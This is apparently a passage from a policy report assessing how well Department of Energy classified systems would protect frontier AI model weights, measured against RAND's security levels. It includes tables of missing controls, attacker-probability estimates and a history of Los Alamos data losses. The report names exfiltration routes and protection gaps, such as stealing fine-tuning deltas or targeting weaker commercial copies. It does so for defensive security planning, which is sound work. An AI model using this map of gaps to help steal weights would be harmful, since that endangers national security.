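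DOE's access lists and Sigma categories follow the same logic, which suits weapon secrets because people can carry them in their heads. Searching a warhead designer at the door can't stop that knowledge from leaving, so DOE has to choose people with such knowledge carefully, tell each of them as little as possible, and look for signs that one has changed sides.

Model weights are too large to memorize, so output-rate limits and exit searches still work against a disloyal employee whom vetting has missed. The data monitoring in DOE's insider threat program is also much more likely to catch someone exporting a huge file than someone revealing a fact about a weapon in conversation.

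Weights can therefore stay secure through some vetting failures that would expose a weapon secret. DOE's controls on staff are still valuable because the few people who operate the limits and searches could switch them off. The SL5 draft's private vetting tiers are meant for the same group, but private vetters lack the government's powers to investigate.

Compartments at a DOE laboratory cannot protect the methods behind a commercial model, because the company's researchers already know them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen insight is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it, while stolen weights are ready to run. An organization might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. A laboratory that hosts someone else's model is in a similar position, although a thief could learn some of the methods from the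 weights.

### Can outsiders check a program they cannot see?

Small access lists also keep out people who might find mistakes. RAND wants outsiders to test a system from level 2 up, but a tester cannot examine a program without access to it. The executive order lets an agency limit access even for the government's own classification watchdog, the Information Security Oversight Office, to its director and one other employee, or to the director alone for extraordinarily sensitive programs.

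In DOE's intelligence work, few people outside the intelligence office may be able to notice a weakness that the office overlooks. Federal field offices oversee the contractors that run the laboratories, but under a February 2026 DOE order, their staff have "no presumption of access" to SCI and must show that they need it for their mission, for critical or high-risk oversight, or in an emergency. The intelligence office accredits the SCI rooms, approves the computers, accepts the risks, reviews security incidents and runs the insider threat program.

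Defenders of small lists can reply that inspectors can still review a program that is closed to the public. The Department of Energy (DOE) requires programs to give timely access to field staff reviewing high-risk work and to cooperate with its inspector general and GAO. GAO's criticism of the insider threat program shows that outside reviewers can find serious faults in DOE's security, even if DOE is slow to fix them. Adding five inspectors to a list of 51 people would lengthen it by only about a tenth. The inspectors could test the protected system without access to the real weights, by putting a dummy file of the same size in it and trying to smuggle the file out.

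This reply is convincing for security tests. It is weaker for checking whether the model gives weapon designers dangerous or wrong advice, because an inspector would have to read and understand classified questions and answers. Even security tests depend heavily on who chooses the inspectors. The Department of Energy lets its intelligence office apply a need-to-know test when the inspector general or GAO investigates, so the office under review helps decide what its reviewers may see.

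## Do the rules for classified information cover model weights?

DOE can put model weights in a special access program only if the weights are classified, which depends mainly on who produced them and what they contain. DOE's guards and network controls protect everything on a classified computer, including unclassified files. Unclassified weights can therefore be well protected inside one laboratory but have no special legal status anywhere else.

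### Two legal tests

Executive Order 13526 still defined the general rules in August 2026, according to ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a post by the head of the Information Security Oversight Office. The Obama administration order sets four conditions for classifying information:

- An official with the authority to classify makes the decision.
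- The government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had someone produce it.
- The information falls into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
- The official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause.

The weights of a leading model could probably meet all of these conditions except the second. A company that trains a model with its own money owns the weights, and a government agency does not become their owner by paying to use the model.

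The word "control" leaves some room for argument, since a laboratory clearly controls a copy in its own vault. But the order's 1995 predecessor defined control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to information. Under that definition, possessing the weights is not enough, because the company originated them. The current order also bars officials from classifying information if there is significant doubt about the need, or in order to restrain competition. An official who wanted to classify one company's weights but not its rivals' would have to answer the objection that the aim was to restrain competition.

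The Atomic Energy Act covers information regardless of who owns it. DOE's regulation under the act, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018), defines Restricted Data as all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material, or using that material to produce energy, except data DOE has declassified or removed from the category. New information that fits the definition is presumed classified until DOE's director of classification decides otherwise, so lawyers call it "born secret." If a private person produced the information without a government contract, the secretary or deputy secretary of energy must decide in writing whether it is Restricted Data, and neither can delegate the decision.

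### Could a company's weights be born secret?

Most of what a general-purpose model learns has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The difficult case is a model that can combine public physics into a working weapon design. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the weights of such a model might be Restricted Data as soon as training puts that information in them.

Zhang and Henderson's main precedent is a 1979 case about *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had used public sources and interviews, but the government argued that the danger lay in bringing certain concepts together for the first time. The judge temporarily blocked publication. Zhang and Henderson note that the ruling does not bind other courts, so it is a weak basis for predicting how another court would treat a model.

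They also distinguish between published weights and weights that a company keeps private. They suggest that if the company can filter the model's answers, perhaps only the dangerous answers are classified. This makes sense for customers, who see only the filtered answers, but not for a thief, who would run the weights without the filter. DOE's regulation counts anything that "contains or reveals" classified information as classified matter, which seems to include a file that yields a weapon design when someone runs it.

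If DOE found that a commercial model's weights were Restricted Data, the company would presumably have to withdraw the model and keep its own uncleared engineers away from the files, so DOE has good reason to avoid such a finding. The finding also would not protect the weights by itself, because DOE's security orders do not bind a company without a DOE contract, and such a company has no approved vault or network for the files.

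Congress could write a broader law. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, see the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. They think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they describe classifying the research as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which US courts rarely allow. Weights would therefore be easier to regulate than the methods behind them.

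Export law already gives the government some power over private models, though its extent is unclear. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing them from everyone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a user's question is probably not an export, while giving someone the weights probably counts as releasing technology. The Biden administration had planned an export category for weights, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. Even a clear export rule would mainly limit who could receive a company's weights, without requiring DOE-style vaults, networks or clearances.

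### Weights trained on classified data

The law is easier to apply when the government fine-tunes a company's model on classified data. MIT Technology Review's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, from March 2026, describes a plan to train a copy of a model this way in an accredited data center. The Pentagon would remain the only owner of the data, and company staff would get clearance to see it only in rare cases, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*.

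A copy of a model fine-tuned on classified data meets the executive order's ownership condition because it is produced for the government. It would be classified if it could reveal that data. Its classification level is harder to determine. The order requires people who extract or summarize classified information to carry its markings over to the new document and mark which portions are classified. No one can mark portions of the weights, because fine-tuning can change a huge number of them slightly, leaving no distinct section to mark. The safe choice is to classify the whole file at the level of the most sensitive data used in training.

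Government-wide guidance does not settle whether weights become classified when a model trains on classified information. A March notice from ISOO (2026) prohibits agency staff from entering classified information into AI systems connected to unaccredited environments, but it does not address this question.

A laboratory can avoid the question by letting the model read classified documents without training on them. The documents enter the model's working memory with each request, and the weights stay as the company delivered them. The requests, answers and logs are classified, but the weights are not.

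### Models the government trains itself

If DOE staff train a model from scratch on DOE machines, the government owns it, and officials can classify it if it meets the other conditions. A model that learned weapon designs from Restricted Data would probably be "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it was created. Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024) described the laboratory's plans for internal language models for both public and classified research.

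Los Alamos National Laboratory has also used its Venado supercomputer for a model that predicts how materials fail, which is much narrower than a general-purpose assistant. The Genesis Mission, a federal program to apply AI to science that began in November 2025, may produce more models of this kind. Scientific American reports that the program will use AI to search DOE's archive of classified experiments and weapons tests.

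### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

In the best-documented case at DOE, OpenAI announced an agreement in January 2025 to install o1 or a related reasoning model on Venado, with help from Microsoft, for researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia to share (*Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). On the same day, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said it would move Venado to a classified network.

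In May, OpenAI representatives brought the weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 article based on a visit there. The model was o3, which OpenAI was already selling to the public.

Vox dates Venado's change of networks to August 2025, while Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on August 28 that the machine had moved "earlier this year." The laboratory said Venado was now running o3 on its Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, of which it has 2,560. The planned work included studying how plutonium ages. The move cut off several unclassified projects, and Vox gives this as one big reason for two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision. Vox reported that both would debut in summer 2026 and that one would be used for weapons research.

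Staff use the model from their desktop computers much as the public uses ChatGPT. According to Vox, the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. Researchers at Livermore share Venado, so the classified network presumably runs to California. Vox also reports that AI is now trained on data from old nuclear tests, but it does not report that anyone has fine-tuned o3 on that data.

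Much less public information is available about later models. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (December 2025) refers to "advanced reasoning models" on Venado without naming any. OpenAI has released stronger models since o3, and if Los Alamos has installed one, spies would have more reason to steal the laboratory's copy.

The announcements about Venado mention no other company's models. In June 2026, NNSA opened a cloud system with Amazon that is the first with enterprise authorization to process Secret Restricted Data (NNSA, 2026). It will support NNSA's Genesis Mission work and connect the agency's laboratories and plants, but the announcement does not identify any AI models. The Pentagon has agreements with OpenAI and xAI to run their models in classified settings, according to the MIT Technology Review, but those agreements do not show what runs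 at DOE.

It is also unclear who can access the weight files. The laboratory has its own high-performance computing staff, and OpenAI promised that researchers with security clearances would consult on safety, alongside a "careful and selective review of use cases." In their announcements, neither organization explains who holds the encryption keys, who installs updates, whether the laboratory's administrators can read the weights, whether OpenAI's or Microsoft's staff can log in, or whether anyone has classified the weights. The number of potential insiders could be three or several dozen.

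### The copy that stays behind

The briefcases and the classified network protect one copy of o3. OpenAI had to keep other copies of the same weights to run its commercial service. An attacker could target OpenAI or a cloud company that hosts the model instead of Los Alamos. RAND's list of attack routes includes the use of additional, less secure copies.

Further securing the laboratory's copy of the weights does little to prevent theft if the company's copy is much easier to steal. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a state has a 5 percent chance of stealing the weights from the laboratory and a 60 percent chance of stealing them from the company. If it tries both and the attempts are independent, it succeeds about 62 percent of the time. Making the laboratory impenetrable lowers that to 60 percent, while halving the risk at the company lowers it to about 34 percent. The laboratory's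 copy adds a little risk because it is one more place to attack.

DOE's arrangement does protect the questions that the laboratory's weapon designers ask, which may be more sensitive than the model. If the network works as intended, OpenAI's commercial systems never receive those questions. The isolated copy of the model would also keep running if someone sabotaged OpenAI's servers.

For the three kinds of model, the answer depends on where the other copies are:

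| Model | Probable legal status | Copies outside DOE | Whose security decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company model that a laboratory runs unchanged | Unclassified | The same weights, at the company and its cloud providers | The company's |
| Company model fine-tuned on classified data | Classified | The original weights only | DOE's for the secrets, the company's for general abilities |
| Model that DOE trains from scratch on its own machines | Classified, if it meets the conditions | None, if DOE never releases it | DOE's |

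The fine-tuned model has a further weakness, because engineers can store fine-tuning as a small set of extra numbers to combine with the original weights. A thief who already had the original weights from the company would need only those numbers. If they take up 1 percent of the space of a one-terabyte model, or 10 gigabytes, stealing them over a connection capped at one megabit per second would take less than a day, compared with about three months for the whole model. A laboratory that fine-tunes a commercial model should therefore set its output-rate limit by the size of the changes, because the company may already have lost the original weights.

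A model kept entirely inside DOE is still only as safe as its least protected copy. If Los Alamos trained a model and shared it with Livermore, Sandia and NNSA's new cloud, a spy could try to steal it from any of the four. Different officials may have approved those systems, with different security flaws still unfixed.

A company could put its own model in the same position as a government model by keeping the weights only at a DOE site. This would make commercial sense only if the company did not plan to sell the model, at least not yet. The company would have to delete every other copy, including backups and checkpoints saved during training, and DOE would struggle to confirm that it had. Training the model at the DOE site from the start would work better, because no outside copy would exist.

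## Which RAND level do DOE protections reach, measure by measure?

RAND lists 98 measures that first appear at levels 3, 4 and 5. Published rules firmly require about a fifth of them for a classified DOE computer. For almost half, a rule covers the subject but leaves the important details to local plans, most of which are not public. For the remaining third, there is no public evidence that DOE requires the measure.

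The tables below use three grades:

- Rule: a public DOE rule, or a federal rule that DOE must follow, requires the measure or something close to it.
- Local: a public rule covers the subject, but a site plan or a local official decides how strong the protection is.
- None: no public rule requires the measure, although an unpublished plan may.

| RAND level | Rule | Local | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
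| 3 | 13 | 18 | 9 | 40 |
| 4 | 5 | 19 | 17 | 41 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| All three | 19 | 45 | 34 | 98 |

The grades are judgments, and another reader could reasonably grade several measures differently. Most are based on two Department of Energy orders, the 2024 cybersecurity order and the August 2026 security order, both of which Fermilab's contract listed that month. The counts treat every measure equally, although an output-rate limit protects weights far more than a risk register does.

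### Level 3

| Level 3 measure | Grade | Closest public rule |
|---|---|---|
| Few, centrally managed copies of the weights | Local | Site plans control copies of classified files |
| Cloud network reserved for sensitive data | Rule | Classified data needs a cloud authorized to hold it |
| Machines used only for the weights and their keys | Local | Sites decide what shares a machine |
| Data centers always guarded or locked | Rule | Federal storage rules for classified material |
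| Frequent searches for intruders | Local | Sites set guard posts and patrols |
| Routine searches for unauthorized devices | Local | Searches for bugs, with no public schedule |
| Interfaces that stop users from copying weights | Local | RAND also accepts an isolated network, which a site may choose |
| Minimal, trusted code around the weights | None | No equivalent |
| No model access that escapes monitoring | Local | Monitoring covers users; sites decide how it treats model requests |
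| Caps on access and approval by two people | Local | Need to know, but no headcount or second approver |
| Human review of sensitive activity | Rule | Specialists investigate alerts from user monitoring |
| Automatic detection of unusual activity | Rule | Sites must define normal traffic and analyze departures |
| Blocking of malicious requests to the model | None | The order does not discuss AI models |
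| Frequent checks for signs of a break-in | Local | Detection software; sites decide on deeper checks |
| Comparison of software with a trusted copy | Local | The NIST catalog covers it; sites select controls |
| Federal rules for contractors with sensitive unclassified data | Rule | Classified systems follow stricter rules |
| Defense Department's top certification for such contractors | Local | The NIST catalog covers similar ground |
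| Detection of inputs meant to trick the model | None | The order does not discuss AI models |
| Limit on requests per account | None | The order does not discuss AI models |
| Critical updates within two to seven days | Local | Each office sets its own deadlines |
| Login checks for devices that join the network | Local | Sites choose the method |
| "Advanced" stage of zero trust | Local | A yearly plan, with no required stage |
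| Hardware from reviewed suppliers | Rule | Staff must assess suppliers before buying |
| Inventory of all software | Rule | The order requires one |
| Suppliers as secure as the organization | Local | Staff review an auditor's report |
| Software that enforces policies automatically | Local | The order encourages automation |
| Only compliant devices on the network | Rule | Only government-issued or otherwise approved equipment |
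| Staff awareness of monitoring | Rule | A login banner that users must accept |
| Security training | Rule | Yearly training and quarterly phishing exercises |
| A way to report security risks | Rule | Users must report suspected weaknesses immediately |
| Insider threat program | Rule | Covers all federal and contractor employees |
| Continuous penetration testing | Local | Required on "applicable" systems |
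| Tests of physical security | Local | Site plans set them |
| Elite outside red team | Local | "Frequent" exercises, on a schedule each office sets |
| Register of security risks | Rule | Offices update it every quarter |
| Decoy files that reveal intruders | None | Optional in the NIST catalog |
| Security team of at least two dozen | None | No minimum size |
| A team member who has faced state hackers | None | No equivalent |
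| Team members from several leading organizations | None | No equivalent |
| Two independent security layers | None | No count of layers |

At level 3, DOE does best on rules about people. Before logging in, users must accept a banner stating that they have no reasonable expectation of privacy and that the government may record anything they do. RAND wants employees to know they are monitored because that deters some of them. It also asks for extensive screening every six months of anyone with access to the weights, whereas DOE relies on continuous automated record checks.

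For the row on copying weights, RAND accepts either restricted software interfaces or an isolated network. DOE protections would clearly fall short on the first, but a laboratory could pass on the second with a closed room and good searches. A network that reaches desktops in several buildings would not qualify, because the searches would have to cover every room with a terminal.

DOE requires outside testing in one area, through a cybersecurity order that tells sites to use "high-quality firms specializing in application security" for independent evaluations. RAND's level 3 requires a stronger test by an elite outside team, whose members would need clearances to work on a classified system.

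A cluster can have fewer independent layers than it has protections. Suppose it has no outside connection, encrypts its stored files, requires a smart card to log in, records what users do, and sits in a vault whose guards search people on the way out. An intruder who controls the operating system can probably get past the login and the recording together, and can read the weights in memory once the machine has decrypted them. Of the remaining two protections, isolation stops remote theft but not a person carrying out a drive. The searches stop that person but would not prevent theft over a hidden network link. By RAND's definition, each layer must hold even if all the others have failed, so it is debatable whether this cluster has even two.

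### Level 4

| Level 4 measure | Grade | Closest public rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only in physically separate setups | Local | Sites document connections and draw the boundary |
| Protection against eavesdropping and simple TEMPEST attacks | Rule | DOE's technical security order |
| Hardware output-rate limit | None | Leak-blocking software "as technology becomes available" |
| No unneeded cameras, speakers, ports or antennas | Local | Wireless rules and site plans |
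| Confidential computing, when available | None | Encryption rules cover stored and moving data only |
| Guarding that stops even two people acting together | Local | Sites set guard posts |
| Record of every entry | Local | Site plans describe the access system |
| No phones or other devices near the weights | Local | Sites write the list of banned items |
| Simple, specialized hardware on every outside connection | None | Cross-domain solutions cover only some links |
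| 24-hour wait before changes to key code | None | No equivalent |
| Logs that nobody can edit | Local | Sites restrict who handles monitoring data |
| Alerts on all traffic outside known patterns | Local | Sites set alert thresholds |
| Detection of malicious model outputs | None | The order does not discuss AI models |
| Small random changes to model outputs | None | The order does not discuss AI models |
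| Stripped-down operating systems | Local | Least privilege, but no required type of system |
| Very strong random passwords and keys | Rule | Login with a smart card or equivalent |
| "Optimal" stage of zero trust | Local | A yearly plan, with no required stage |
| Audited source code for all hardware | None | No equivalent |
| Automatic device checks before access | Local | Zero-trust plans may include them |
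| Break-in detection on all devices | Rule | Detection software on every endpoint |
| Only approved applications may run | Local | The NIST catalog covers it; sites select controls |
| Verified build process for all software | Local | General rules on software suppliers |
| Advanced tools, including some hidden from staff | None | No equivalent |
| Ban on unauthorized devices near the network | Local | Sites write the list of banned items |
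| No access to the weights for outside companies | Local | A cleared outsider may qualify |
| Military-style screening of people with direct access | Local | A DOE program exists, but DOE must designate the posts |
| Occasional integrity tests of staff | Local | Polygraphs for some posts |
| Continuing research into attacks on the weight interface | None | No equivalent |
| Red-team tests of physical security | Local | Site plans set them |
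| Testers who have faced intelligence services | None | No equivalent |
| Software that keeps trying to smuggle data out | None | No equivalent |
| Testers who try to smuggle the weights out | None | No equivalent |
| FedRAMP High controls | Local | Depends on how officials rate the system |
| Security team of about 100 | None | No minimum size |
| Ten team members who have faced state hackers | None | No equivalent |
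| Staff who can find unknown software flaws | None | No equivalent |
| Security team with a veto | Local | An official can refuse approval, but weighs the mission |
| Secrecy about the protections themselves | Rule | Operations security plans |
| Vetting of investors | Rule | Review of foreign ownership |
| Leak prevention above other goals | None | The order aims for "cost-effective" protection |
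| Four independent security layers | None | No count of layers |

Several protections associated with weapons laboratories, such as guard posts and phone bans, have only a Local grade because the Department of Energy's August 2026 order moved them into site plans. They are probably as strict as before at most sites, but outsiders can no longer cite a DOE-wide rule that requires them. Rooms for SCI are an exception because they follow federal standards.

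These tables omit DOE's firmest technical rule, which concerns NSA-approved encryption. RAND already requires strong encryption of stored and transmitted weights at level 2, so DOE gets no credit for this rule at the higher levels.

DOE's rule on investors closely matches RAND's recommendation. Its August order requires contractors that will handle classified material to pass a review of foreign ownership, control or influence, and RAND suggests using the government's guidelines for such reviews as a template. The review covers the company that runs the laboratory, but a company that only supplies an AI model and never handles classified material might not need one.

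The most important gap at level 4 is the lack of an output-rate limit. DOE's closest rule calls for sites to add software that recognizes sensitive content and blocks it from leaving, once the technology is available and the office makes it a priority. An intruder might get around such software by encrypting the weights to disguise them. A hardware cap on output rate slows the theft even if the weights are disguised.

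Whether a classified network needs a cap on output depends on where its boundary lies. If officials treat the whole network as one protected setup, no data leaves it continuously, so there is nothing to cap, but RAND's rules on ports and devices then apply to every desktop. If the boundary surrounds only the cluster, each connection to a desktop counts as output. RAND favors the narrower boundary, since it counts an AI company's own offices as outside a protected data center.

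A cap on output would not inconvenience a small group. For a one-terabyte model, RAND's suggested limit allows about 400 tokens per second. Shared among 40 weapon designers, that is about 450 words a minute each, faster than most people read. The cybersecurity order does not prevent a laboratory from installing such a cap.

### Level 5

| Level 5 measure | Grade | Closest public rule |
|---|---|---|
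| Completely isolated network, or a sealed device for the weights | Local | DOE permits links between sites |
| Noise and delays that hide leaked signals | Local | TEMPEST rules, with details not public |
| Mathematical proof that key hardware is correct | None | Related entries in the NIST catalog |
| Several armed guards at all times | Local | Sites set guard posts |
| Nobody works with the system alone | None | One authorized person may work alone |
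| Weekly device inspections | Local | Searches for bugs, with no public schedule |
| Communication parts physically removed or disabled | Local | Wireless rules and site plans |
| Outside connections only for critical production uses | Local | Written agreements for connections |
| No recovery of lost keys | None | No equivalent |
| Protection equivalent to Top Secret and SCI rules | Rule | Only for systems that hold such information |
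| Constant answering time | None | The order does not discuss AI models |
| Software only from the organization or an extremely reliable source | Local | Risk assessment of suppliers |
| Hardware only from the organization or an extremely reliable source | Local | Risk assessment of suppliers |
| Personal protection for executives and custodians | None | No equivalent |
| Team that hunts for unknown software flaws | None | No equivalent |
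| Security ahead of keeping the system running | None | The order requires plans to restore service |
| Eight independent security layers | None | No count of layers |

The only Rule grade at level 5 is for Top Secret and SCI protection. A Secret network certainly fails this measure, because the public standard for Secret networks is lower. RAND requires only equivalent protection, not government accreditation of the facility, so a company could in principle meet this measure too.

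No published rule requires a DOE laboratory to isolate a classified network completely, though a laboratory could do so. Los Alamos's classified network is cut off from the internet but presumably connects to Livermore. DOE permits such links, as well as cross-domain solutions, while the isolated network RAND describes has neither.

RAND's level 5 requires outside software and hardware to come from a source as trustworthy as the national security agencies or the makers they recommend. DOE's rules help manage supplier risk, but they let laboratories buy from ordinary commercial suppliers. DOE contractors need policies on software bills of materials, which list a program's components, and supplier contracts must let the laboratory switch providers. Venado runs OpenAI models on Nvidia chips, and no public document shows that anyone has vetted either to RAND's level 5 standard.

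RAND also recommends that nobody interact with the system alone, but the Department of Energy (2026) allows a single authorized person to attend even Sigma 14 and 15 weapon data.

DOE's priorities conflict with RAND's in one area. The cybersecurity order requires tested plans for restoring a system after a failure, as one would expect for computers that support nuclear weapons. RAND would rather leave a broken system down than connect an outside device to repair it. A laboratory can satisfy both if it plans ahead and keeps spare parts and tools inside the isolated network.

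### Do other public rules fill the gaps?

For classified computers, DOE's cybersecurity order directs laboratories to CNSSI 1253, which selects a baseline of controls from the NIST catalog. A measure missing from the order could therefore still be in that baseline.

The SL5 draft standard offers indirect evidence that CNSSI 1253 does not already require the most important measures. The draft covers only what is new or different compared with existing high-security baselines, and it includes AI chips that protect data from their own host computer and a physical cap on bandwidth around the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would have had little reason to include these if CNSSI 1253 already required them. This is an inference, because they have not yet published their detailed comparison with CNSSI 1253.

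The NIST catalog itself has related entries:

| Missing from the DOE order | Related entry in the NIST catalog | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware output-rate limit | Preventing data from leaking out | How to prevent it |
| Hardware output-rate limit | Reducing the capacity of hidden signaling channels | Ordinary outputs, such as a model's answers |
| Mathematical proof of hardware | Formal specifications from developers | Whether a baseline or site plan selects it |
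| Count of independent layers | Defense in depth | How many layers, and whether each works alone |

The entry on defense in depth calls for controls that reinforce one another, which is almost the opposite of RAND's test, because such controls may also fail together. None of the related entries is detailed enough to change a rating from None to Rule, but they give a laboratory an accepted place in its security plan to add the measure.

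### Why a single number misleads

Applied strictly, RAND's levels absurdly place every classified DOE computer at level 1, including any that meet the rules for Top Secret and SCI material. The levels are cumulative, so one missing measure caps a system's level however strong its other protections are. Level 2 requires a program through which outsiders can report flaws, such as a bug bounty. DOE has a reporting program, but it excludes national security systems and forbids outsiders to ask for payment.

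The measure behind the cap would make almost no difference, since the public cannot reach an isolated classified network to test it. Passwords are a similar case. RAND's examples for level 2 include changing passwords every several months, while DOE's order forbids forced regular changes once a system requires phishing-resistant login. A strict checker would mark DOE down for this, though its approach is at least as safe.

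RAND considers AI-specific measures, such as training a model to resist inputs designed to fool it, less reliable than most of the others on its lists, and reports that many experts think decoy files do not work. Level 4 includes a source-code audit of all hardware, which probably prevents any laboratory or company that uses commercial AI chips from rising above level 3.

There is still a good reason for the cumulative rule. RAND points out that attackers can reach the weights by independent routes, so extra guards do not make up for weak software. An average across all 98 measures would hide the gaps that attackers look for. A fairer method is to ask which route each missing measure leaves open and whether something else closes it. For example, a missing output-rate limit leaves a route open on any system that sends answers to other machines, while the missing bug bounty opens no obvious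 route into an isolated computer.

Judging DOE by the attackers it would stop gives a more favorable picture. RAND counts eight attack routes that are probably out of reach for lesser attackers but feasible for states, and DOE has public rules against most of them:

- Clearance investigations make it harder to plant an agent as a job candidate.
- Vaults, searches and armed guards counter secret entry and armed break-ins.
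- Reviews of foreign ownership limit an investor's hold over the contractor.
- TEMPEST measures reduce the signals that equipment leaks.
- A closed network keeps outsiders from sending a model the many requests needed to work out its weights.

DOE's protections are weaker against the other two, hidden backdoors in commercial products and attacks on tamper-resistant hardware. The two methods disagree because DOE's rules are designed to stop spies who recruit people and get into buildings, while RAND's lists give more space to controls on software, AI models and testing.

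### Scores for three DOE environments

All three environments below score 1 if the lists are applied strictly. The second column gives the score after leaving out measures that make no sense on a closed network and accepting reasonable substitutes. The third is an inference about attackers, since no public test exists.

| Environment | List score with substitutes | Attackers it would probably stop |
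|---|---|---|
| Secret network that links laboratories | 2 | All of OC2, and the crime syndicates in OC3 |
| SCI system | 2 | Most of OC3, possibly some of OC4 |
| Special access program on an isolated network in one vault | 3, if the site plan fills certain gaps | OC3, and plausibly much of OC4 |

The Secret network fails level 3 because it is too large for the isolated-room option, and DOE requires neither a restricted interface nor a second person to approve copies of the weights. A crime syndicate with ten people and $1 million would have trouble reaching the network without inside help, but its administrators already have access. Monitoring might catch an administrator who steals the weights, though perhaps only after the weights have left the building. RAND's level 3 covers both syndicates and insiders, so the network meets only half of it.

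The score of 2 is a minimum for the DOE network because it counts only what published rules can establish. People familiar with security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic placed both companies at or just below level 3, but those ratings draw on examinations of the companies' security, so this evidence doesn't justify ranking DOE below them. A closed weapons network may well be safer than companies that serve millions of customers over the internet.

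An SCI system also meets the Top Secret and SCI measure at level 5. Some measures graded Local become requirements, because federal standards govern the system's rooms and the devices people bring into them. The list score does not change, because the gaps specific to weights remain. The system does protect better against insiders, since a disloyal administrator has a harder time bringing a drive into the room.

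It is much less clear how an SCI system would fare against OC4, a routine operation by a leading state. RAND's experts gave such an operation a 40 to 60 percent chance each of placing an agent in an average company, getting past its locks, and gaining a hold over the organization. If DOE's controls cut each chance to 20 percent and the attempts were independent, an operation that tried all three would still succeed with at least one about 49 percent of the time. At 10 percent each, it would do so about 27 percent of the time. Success on one route only brings the attacker closer to the weights, so the chance of a complete theft would be lower. Nobody has published an estimate of how much DOE's controls reduce these chances.

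The best argument for a higher score is that intelligence agencies already trust SCI systems with secrets that leading states badly want. Some of RAND's experts also believed that the level 3 measures would stop anyone. But the agencies' trust shows that they accept the risk, as an authorization to operate does. The rules are also changing. According to GovWin IQ's *Updated DOE Intelligence Order Increases Contractor Responsibilities* (2026), DOE replaced its 1992 intelligence order only in late February. The old order covered only foreign intelligence, while the new one also covers cyber intelligence and insider threats and adds mandatory counterintelligence requirements to contracts.

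The special access program scores highest because a small group makes RAND's limits easy to meet. In the earlier example of 51 people, 11 could reach the weights and three could copy them. RAND's level 3 allows up to 50 people with direct access on an isolated network and 20 who can copy. If the network stays inside one vault, the program also satisfies the rule on interfaces. The site plan would still have to require a second approver, independent layers and serious outside testing. Limiting the output rate on any link that leaves the vault would cover the most important part of level 4.

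This score is the easiest to dispute because no public rule requires the design it describes. A special access program restricts who may know a secret, but it does not by itself require an isolated network. A laboratory could run such a program on a shared classified system with extra passwords, which might score no better than the SCI system. The public cannot check which arrangement any real program uses. A laboratory that wanted the stronger version could write the searches and access limits into its site security plan, which is binding once approved.

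## How well have classified systems withstood spies and insiders?

No public test has measured how well a DOE classified system withstands attacks by a foreign intelligence service. The closest substitute is the short record of publicly known breaches at DOE and at other US agencies with similar rules. Most of these cases involve an insider or something small enough to carry.

### Los Alamos in 2000 and 2006

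On May 7, 2000, as a wildfire threatened Los Alamos, staff went to move two hard drives into a fireproof vault and found them gone. The drives held nuclear weapons secrets and belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which responds to nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks. FBI investigators suspected that they had been missing since March 28, 40 days earlier, according to Route Fifty's *Top officials promise to solve mystery of disappearing, reappearing drives* (2000). The last full inventory was in January.

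The team then waited nearly three weeks to tell the laboratory's director, John Browne, as Route Fifty reported in *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says* (2000). On June 16, investigators found the drives behind a copy machine in a room they had searched repeatedly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*.

Twenty-six people had unrestricted access to the vault, fewer than the 50 that RAND's level 3 allows on an isolated network, yet the FBI never worked out who had taken the drives. A reliable record of who removed what would have helped more than a shorter access list. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson told senators that staff had not followed the procedures he had introduced.

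The FBI closed the case after seven months without finding evidence of espionage or a leak, IT World Canada reported. This is only weak evidence that nothing leaked, because someone can copy a drive without leaving a trace on it. Browne said that new limits on moving large files from classified to unclassified systems made copying inside the laboratory impossible. Such transfers were a known danger after the case of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who admitted copying classified files that investigators never found. But Browne conceded that someone could have taken the drives home and copied them there, which an output-rate limit would not have prevented either.

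Los Alamos responded with bar codes for stored drives and sign-out sheets. In *Another Computer Hard Drive is Missing at Los Alamos*, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, cited unnamed sources who said that another drive vanished under the new system and that DOE never investigated. GAO later listed a similar loss among DOE's most serious incidents. The laboratory could not account for nine classified items, including data disks, during a move to another building. DOE concluded that someone had probably destroyed them before the move, which means it had no record of their destruction.

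In October 2006, police searching a Los Alamos home for drugs found classified papers and files that a contract worker with a DOE clearance had taken from the national laboratory there. According to the watchdog group POGO, three memory sticks held 408 classified documents. The laboratory had not noticed the loss and might never have noticed it without the drug search.

At the energy secretary's request, DOE's inspector general, Gregory Friedman, examined the case in *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*. He found that some security policies did not exist and that staff ignored others or applied them inconsistently, according to the Associated Press's *Security has major flaws*. Safeguards on the computers were not working as intended, and neither the laboratory nor federal officials monitored them adequately. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory*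 (2008) describes the theft as the latest in a series of high-profile incidents there over almost a decade.

### DOE's recent cases

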